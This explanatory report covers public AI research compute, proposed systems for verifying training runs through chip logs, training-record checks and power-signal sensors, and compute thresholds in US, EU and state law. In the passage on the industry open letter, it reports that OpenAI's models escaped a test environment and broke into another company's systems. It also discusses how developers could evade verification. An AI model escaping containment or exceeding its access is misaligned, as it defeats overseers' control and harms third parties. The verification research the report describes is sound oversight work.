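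The United States launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. According to the National Science Foundation, which leads it, the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private-sector partners. These include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (Government Executive, 2026), so researchers who want to test industry's claims may depend on resources from the companies they are testing.

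The pilot was due to end in January 2026. Instead, the NSF is turning it into a long-term programme and has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing power and will train the people who use it. Mann Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the operations centre. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in the year to establish the NAIRR formally.

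Britain built its own supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which opened in July 2025, gives researchers and small companies free access to both. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in April 2026 and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, both unchanged since the launch. In January 2026, the government had promised a £36 million expansion of AIRR capacity at Cambridge by that spring, in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026).

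These machines are large for universities but small by industry standards. If each of Isambard-AI's chips counts as one H100, the whole machine can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, a training run the size of GPT-4's would occupy all of it for about five months. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which Isambard-AI would need more than five years to supply. Academics could therefore repeat a leading training run from 2023 if everyone else stopped using the machine, but not one from 2025.

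The newest American public systems are in a similar position. Lux, a US government supercomputer with more than 4,000 AMD chips, opened to scientists in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* gives its theoretical speed as 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second at very low (4-bit) precision. That is less than half the threshold that Executive Order 14110 set in 2023 for companies to report a cluster. Half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to use AI in science.

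The British government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, which probably won't be enough to catch up. Even if the compute used in the largest training runs only doubled each year, well below its recent growth rate, it would grow 32-fold in five years. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and that Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

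The consultancy London Economics nevertheless gave a very positive evaluation, which Salmon describes. It counted 414 projects at 43 British universities, and about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These results suggest that public compute is useful for research, but they don't show whether anyone used it to test a company's claims.

Governments now give other reasons for funding it. The British announcement about Cambridge promised earlier diagnosis of disease, better public services and better climate models, and the NSF emphasises scientific discovery and American leadership. Neither mentions checking AI companies' claims. In June 2026 the British technology secretary announced a £750 million AI supercomputer, due to join the AIRR in 2030. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* defends such spending, arguing that if a country rents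 AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch".

This change of purpose affects who gets the chips. The British government also uses the AIRR to support start-ups through its Sovereign AI Fund, and in June 2026 it doubled the compute available to them. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI and Dawn could supply only about 57 million by running non-stop for a year with the chips they had in April. London Economics found that the AIRR had met demand during the period it studied, but already saw signs of a shortage as start-ups began to receive their share. Academics who want to test AI companies' claims now have to compete for time with start-ups that are building their own frontier models.

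## Proposals to monitor and verify training runs

Most of the 2020 proposals assumed a developer who wanted outsiders to believe its claims. A legal limit on training runs also has to work when a developer is hiding violations, and an agreement between rival states has to work when a government is hiding them. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, designed a system for both cases in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The title refers to a language model that DeepMind published in 2022.

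Shavit proposed a system to assure governments that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. It excluded consumer devices and was meant to let developers keep their models, data and training settings confidential.

### Shavit's design

Shavit's proposed system starts on the chip, which holds a network's weights in memory during training. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights for an inspector to retrieve later. The firmware could save a short fingerprint instead of the weights, so that the inspector learns almost nothing about the model.

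This proposal assumes that the chip's owner can't replace the firmware or alter the log, even though the owner keeps the chip in its own building and may have help from a state's engineers. Remote attestation can confirm which firmware a chip is running, unless someone extracts the chip's key. The firmware also has to find the model's weights among the other data in the chip's memory.

To use a fingerprint, an inspector must be able to connect it to a known training run, so the developer would keep a record of each run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. This works only if a developer can't write a convincing record of a run that never happened. Shavit defined the problem of proving that a transcript is genuine but left it unsolved.

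Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their logs, and ask the developer for the record that explains each fingerprint. If no record explains a fingerprint, the chip has worked on something undeclared. Chips that only serve a finished model to users also hold weights, so the developer would have to show which training run produced those weights. The sample is reliable only if inspectors choose from a complete list of chips and the developer hands over the chips they chose, without substitutes.

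To make the list complete, someone has to track chips from the factory onwards. Otherwise a developer could collect a large stock that no inspector knows about. Tracking is plausible because few companies make advanced chips, but it requires the cooperation of the governments with authority over those companies. Someone would also have to find the chips sold before tracking began and install the new firmware on them. The approach works only if the consumer devices Shavit exempted cannot substitute for data-centre chips in a large training run.

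### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared run. At the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed, 1,000 H100s could train a model of Chinchilla's size in about three weeks. Each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of having taken part. If a chip that took part always reveals it, the chance that 300 samples all miss the run is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspectors catch it with a probability of

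1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

They would need 459 samples to reach 99%.

Logs may be incomplete, however. A chip might have worked on the run too briefly to save a snapshot, or it might have developed a fault. Shavit's formula includes a factor for chips with no usable log. If *p* is the share of all chips that took part, *q* is the share of those with a usable log, and *n* is the number of samples, the probability of catching the run is 1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the same 1,000 chips out of 100,000:

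| Share of the run's chips with a usable log | Chance that 300 samples catch the run | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Inspectors can therefore tolerate random faults, since they can make up for them by taking more samples. Deliberate gaps are worse, because a developer who can switch off logging will do so on the chips inspectors most need to check. Treating every blank log as suspicious would also flag chips with ordinary faults. If faults blanked the logs of 2% of chips with logging switched on, a sample of 300 would contain about six of these and three chips whose logging had been deliberately switched off, and inspectors would have to investigate all nine.

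A developer gains little by running the same job more slowly on fewer chips. If inspectors check 100 chips a month and each log covers the past month, they would make 300 checks during a three-month run on 1,000 chips, each with a 1% chance of picking a chip used in the run. They would make 1,200 checks during a year-long run on 250 chips, each with a 0.25% chance. The chance of detection is 95% in both cases, though the slower run may go unnoticed for longer.

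The largest training runs are the easiest to detect because they use the most chips. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, a developer would need about 43,000 H100s. If the country had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample only six for a 95% chance of finding one used in the run. If it had 10 million, they would need to sample about 700. Enforcing rules on frontier training therefore depends much less on the number of inspections than on whether the logs are genuine and the list of chips is complete. If the chips used for a run aren't on the list, inspectors won't find them even by testing every chip that is.

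### Proving how a developer trained a model

Shavit worked on the unsolved part, the training record, with Choi and Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), they looked for ways to show that a given set of data had produced a given set of weights. An inspector who knows the data can estimate how much compute the run took and check whether the developer included, say, texts on writing cyberattacks.

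Some proposals for verifying training runs built on "proof of learning", a method researchers introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owned a model. The owner shows checkpoints from training, and a checker repeats the training between some of them. Later work found ways to cheat. The method was also meant to catch only people who used less compute than the original run, such as a thief claiming someone else's model, while a developer hiding a violation might be willing to use more.

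Choi and colleagues combined several cheaper tests instead of having an inspector repeat the whole run. They pointed out that a government repeating runs would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers together. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small random variations in the hardware mean that no two runs end with identical weights.

An inspector can check a training run by repeating a few segments of it. The inspector starts from a checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and measures how far the result is from the next reported checkpoint. The distance should be small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment. This is the most reliable test, but it also uses the most compute, so the inspector needs a way to choose which segments to repeat.

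Another test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues believed nobody had documented this effect before. The inspector can take a small sample of the data from each claimed segment and check how well the model handles it at each checkpoint. If the record is true, the advantage peaks immediately after the segment the sample came from, but there is no such peak if the developer invented the checkpoints.

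A dishonest developer might also search for a false training history that does produce the right weights, by choosing convenient starting weights or ordering the data to push the model in a chosen direction. To prevent this, the developer has to derive both the starting weights and the data order from a fingerprint of the entire dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

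Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 that they trained themselves, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. They caught records that joined two separate training runs and records with artificial checkpoints inserted between real ones. They could also tell when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the claimed data.

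Undeclared extra data was harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect it because the inspector doesn't know which examples to try. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% of computer code, the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating that segment's training exposed the difference. Modest additions in only a few segments would escape detection, as would some subtle changes to the weights. The tests are better at detecting a false account of a whole run than a small amount of forbidden data in an otherwise honest one.

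With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For a run that cost $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the tests would cost around $6 million, plus the cost of repeating any segments. A regulator that checks a few frontier runs a year could afford this. But the evidence comes from much smaller models. Training the GPT-2 model took about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than 70 million times larger. The memorisation effect got stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, though it seemed weaker near the end of training.

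The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks and receiving a score, so developers can't fix the order of the data in advance. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2023 because developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

The tests that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 did not protect the developer's secrets, since the inspector receives the data, the weights and the code. They suggested running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which was also part of Shavit's plan. They described the tests as an opening proposal that was not provably robust.

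### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Whether states would accept inspectors in their data centres is a political question, and nuclear arms control has the longest record of similar arrangements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines that record, covering treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

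He found that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failure. The monitoring network for nuclear tests, for example, has about 300 sensor stations, costs roughly $100 million a year, and detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

Few states have really tried to defeat nuclear verification systems. The strongest rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are the Additional Protocols, which since the late 1990s have given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more power to look for secret sites. Baker found only one state, Iran, known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme under such a protocol. Inspectors there discovered that undeclared activities had taken place but couldn't establish the details. A successful secret programme would not appear in the record, although Baker gives reasons to think there have been few.

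The earlier system, which concentrated on sites that governments had declared, is the more useful comparison. No state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the inspectors missed them. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and this became known only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Shavit's random sampling resembles the inspection of declared sites, which worked. The nuclear record suggests that a state would respond by moving the forbidden work elsewhere, so tracking chips may matter more than the quality of inspections.

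Baker concluded that verifying large training runs would pose problems similar to those states had managed before, provided they made two preparations, one of which was to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Under the New START treaty, nuclear inspectors similarly counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the design. Baker estimated that data centre inspections would cost about as much as states already accepted for nuclear sites, or less.

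The other preparation was to start with a limited system that could grow. IAEA inspectors first checked research reactors, then all declared nuclear sites, and only later searched for secret ones. Governments that would have rejected unannounced inspections in the early years accepted them after some experience with milder ones.

Countries without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would put their energy companies at an unfair disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by accepting inspections of their own commercial plants. By analogy, the United States would probably have to open American data centres to foreign inspectors if it wanted access to Chinese ones.

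Baker admitted that states would be less willing to accept expensive verification for AI, because in 2023 they considered AI security a fairly low priority. AI verification would also need to be faster than nuclear verification. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with its strongest agreements. Nuclear inspectors can often tolerate such delays because nuclear programmes usually take years, but a training run can be over within months.

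*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the comparison. Arms control relies on physical measurements that experts from either side can confirm, and no comparable method can detect that an AI system is going to cause harm. This objection is strong against treaties about what models can or will do, but weaker against limits on training compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. A treaty limiting compute would still depend on the link between compute and danger.

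### Later designs and the first measurements

Two long reports in mid-2025 moved from the general case for verification to the details. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses separately how to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a model's evaluation results are authentic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, including Brundage and Heim, proposed six layers of verification. One layer uses functions built into the chips, and the others rely on separate devices or on people, including whistleblowers.

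With several layers, a violation that gets past one check can still be caught by another. If each of six layers missed half of all violations, and they failed independently, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. In practice the failures might be related, because a government that can bribe or threaten inspectors can probably also pressure potential whistleblowers. The layers outside the chip are still useful to a state that doesn't trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese inspectors, for instance, might not trust a report signed by an American chip.

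*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such method. A device on the data centre's external connection records a fingerprint and timestamp for all traffic in both directions. The inspector can later ask the developer to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. The fingerprints don't reveal the data, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. But the device must capture all data that enters or leaves, so the method also needs physical security to stop people from carrying data in or out.

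Other researchers have tried to identify a chip's work from physical signals such as its electric current, which a sensor on the power supply can measure without relying on the chip's own software. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, while the load on a chip that serves users depends on their requests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 ordinary five-second recordings and another 680 that simulated attempts to mislead the inspector, with 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers a harder case, in which an operator hides periods of training within work it has declared as serving users.

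Both projects took their measurements on an Nvidia H200 supplied by Amodo Design. The 1,610 recordings total a little over two hours. They provide real measurements, where earlier work had mostly offered designs, but a data centre with thousands of chips is a very different setting. The signal might be clearer there because chips in a large training run work in sync. However, operators have a legitimate reason to weaken it, since sudden swings in demand can disturb the electricity grid. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites research on stabilising the power use of training data centres.

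False alarms also matter more at that scale. If a sensor correctly identified all 1,000 chips in the earlier example but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,000, it would raise 1,990 alarms, 990 of them false. Inspectors would therefore need a second method to check the alarms.

Relying on earlier research, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet cover work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation of its chips would. It concluded that the technology was better suited to checks on a single chip than to proving what happened in a frontier training run.

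Researchers have tested checks of training records on small models and recorded physical signals from individual chips, but the complete systems remain proposals. No test on a cluster large enough for frontier training appears to be public, and no government is publicly known to sample chips or check training records in the way Shavit described. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys methods of both verification and enforcement. A treaty would need both, because detecting a violation achieves little if nobody can respond to it.

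### A demand from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools of this general kind. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. It also says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together.

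One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatures. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. It appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

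News reports described the letter's demands differently. Gold (2026) wrote in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In the letter, the staff asked only for the ability to do so, and The Decoder noted that they had not called for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN that they supported work on such tools.

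The signers disagreed about what the tools should be. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form they should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

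The letter doesn't mention chips, compute or any particular method of verification, but its argument leads to the problem Shavit worked on, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. The letter shows that people in senior positions want a solution, but it adds no evidence that one would work.

Existing designs also don't fully cover what the signers want to control. Shavit's system is designed to detect large training runs, whereas automated AI research would consist largely of AI systems writing code and running many smaller experiments. Much of that work is inference. Even an inspector who could perfectly distinguish training from inference would not know whether a model was answering customers' questions or helping to design its successor. To limit automated research, a verifier would need to know what the model was working on, which is the information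 companies are least willing to share.

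## Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators have so far chosen a much simpler method than inspecting chips. Their laws rely on developers to count the operations used in a training run, and impose duties on those whose models exceed a set total, called the compute threshold. Researchers began estimating training compute to follow trends in AI. Within about five years, governments were using it to decide which companies had to report to them.

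### From a research suggestion to an executive order

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, including Miles Brundage and Yonadav Shavit, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which called for regulators to oversee models that might have dangerous abilities. A regulator who has to decide before training starts has no model to test, so the paper suggested a simple substitute. Regulation would cover any foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

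Executive Order 14110 used the same number three months later. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) contains three limits:

- **Models:** more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- **Biological models:** more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, if the training data consists mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

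These thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce set others. A company training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the work and how it protected the training process and the model's weights. It also had to report the results of its safety tests, including any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or owned a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

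The order contains no explanation of the numbers. The general limit was five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so it exempted every model known at the time and would probably cover the next generation. The cluster limit, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, was equally far ahead of existing clusters. The biological limit was within reach. AlphaFold 2 had used far less compute, but ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, ten times the limit.

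In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not adopted it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models with a public training-compute estimate above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS had also used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion to define which unpublished model weights needed an export licence, but it abandoned that rule before companies had to comply.

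### The EU's two thresholds

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold roughly identifies which models are at the frontier.

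The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise says that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations was meant to capture the most advanced models. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. A training run of that size would have cost about $50 million under the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4.

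A company with a model in this category has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that companies allocate chips before a large training run begins. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute in advance and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, to notify it before training is complete.

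The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. A company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must comply with the rules while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The EU uses its other figure, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act's definition of the term contains no number, but its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters (another name for weights). The Commission converted this into compute by examining eight models of roughly that size.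 Training them took between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the model with the most parameters used the least compute.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations. It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several research models in its original sample, built by academics and non-profits, were unrepresentative. The threshold therefore depends heavily on which examples the Commission chose. Exceeding it is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, since the model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, and perform a wide range of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose even at 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

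### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

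A year later, Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025), which uses the same compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it when releasing it, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents.

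Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model.

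The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the legislature rewrote in 2026, has nearly the same definitions. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay the office's costs. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed a third such law on 6 July 2026, the first to require annual independent audits. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer and requires the developer to publish each audit report with confidential parts removed.

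| Law | Training compute | Other test | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological data | None | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10<sup>25</sup> (presumption) | Commission can also designate models | Without undue delay | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
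| California SB 1047 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost over $100 million | 72 hours | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | 72 hours | Disclosure from 2027, audits from 2028 |

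The state laws cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use, and they set no separate threshold for biological models. A specialised protein model like ESM3 would therefore probably fall outside them, however much compute was used to train it.

### One model against each threshold

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, is a useful test because Meta disclosed how it trained the model. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model of this type, each token requires about six operations per parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The total is therefore

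6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

which matches the figure Meta published.

| Threshold | Llama 3.1 405B's compute as a multiple | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup>, EU general-purpose models | 380 | Covered |
| 10<sup>23</sup>, US order, biological data | 380 | Not covered, because its data is mostly not biological |
| 10<sup>25</sup>, EU systemic risk | 3.8 | Presumed to pose a systemic risk |
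| 10<sup>26</sup>, US order and all four state bills | 0.38 | Not covered |

The EU set its threshold slightly below the compute used to train the best model of 2023, and the US government set its own well above it. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two falls into the EU's strictest category for general-purpose models but outside every American law with a training-compute threshold. Regulators had no evidence that models become dangerous at a different level of compute in Europe than in the US.

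Meta also published the model's weights. The EU exempts some free and open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Whether compute is a good first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that a threshold should only trigger closer scrutiny of a model, for instance by requiring the company to notify a regulator and test the model. In their view, the test results should then determine which safety measures the company needs. Two months later Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments had implemented them were short-sighted and likely to fail.

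Heim and Koessler said that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. She pointed out that small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones, as Llama 3 8B does Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more data. By the same formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a fivefold difference. A threshold between those figures would still have caught Falcon, the weaker model, and missed Llama 3 8B. Heim and Koessler could reply that both models were well below the legal thresholds, and that a filter for frontier models works as long as the most capable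 models use the most compute. Hooker could answer that a fixed threshold is meant to catch dangerous abilities, which small models will eventually acquire too.

Hooker also doubted that anyone could choose the right number. A threshold seems to imply that risk changes at a certain scale, but researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler don't need such a prediction, since their threshold only triggers further tests. This answers the objection for models above the threshold, but not for those below it, which nobody has to test.

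The EU can designate a dangerous model that falls below its compute threshold, while the American state laws have no such procedure. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against the state laws than against the EU's. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

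Heim and Koessler's best argument for compute thresholds was that they are practical. A developer can easily calculate training compute before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but they come later, and researchers still disagree about how to conduct them. Heim and Koessler also thought that outsiders could verify a developer's compute total. Hooker objected that governments had not explained how to count compute when development involves several stages and several models. The Commission has since partly met her objection by writing detailed rules, but outsiders now have much less information for checking a developer's figure.

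Heim, Koessler and Hooker agreed that fixed compute thresholds go out of date. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures later in the process. Hooker wanted thresholds that adjust automatically to the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would keep pace with frontier models, but a company couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered. It would also release older models from oversight when larger ones appeared, even though the older models had become no safer.

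### Counting compute under the EU rules

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by either of the two methods OpenAI used in 2018, counting the arithmetic operations or multiplying chip time by speed. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. If a model's true total is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a company could therefore report anything from 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

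The total counted toward the systemic-risk threshold should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Many modern models learn partly from synthetic data, which another model generates. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

It can leave out several other things:

- safety tests and other evaluations
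- failed experiments, even if they taught its staff something useful
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one, a process called distillation

Under the last exclusion, a company could spend 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a parent model and then produce a smaller one with a total below 10<sup>25</sup>. The presumption would not apply to the smaller model, even though its abilities came largely from the parent, but the Commission could still designate it. According to JD Supra, the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed covered such distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The 2026 rewrite dropped this provision.

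A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it under EU law if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A company could modify it with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and stay below the one-third limit, although a new model trained with that much compute would automatically count as a systemic risk.

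The limit is lower if the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The original developer can therefore cause other companies to take on extra duties by keeping the figure secret. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these limits now and set the limits mainly with future models in mind.

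American state laws have much shorter rules for counting compute. They count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but don't mention synthetic data or set a margin of error. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that adds a little training to another developer's model therefore appears to be exempt.

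The state laws also give outsiders no easy way to check which developers are covered. An EU notification must state the compute total to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. California's law doesn't require developers to disclose the total, so each developer in effect decides for itself whether the law applies. New York's and Illinois's agencies can choose what information to require in disclosure statements, so they could ask for the total.

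### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contained 33 models, from several developers and countries, that had probably passed the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> covers far fewer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports "only a handful" in 2026 and cites unnamed analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2026 count may be too low because the leading developers no longer publish their compute totals.

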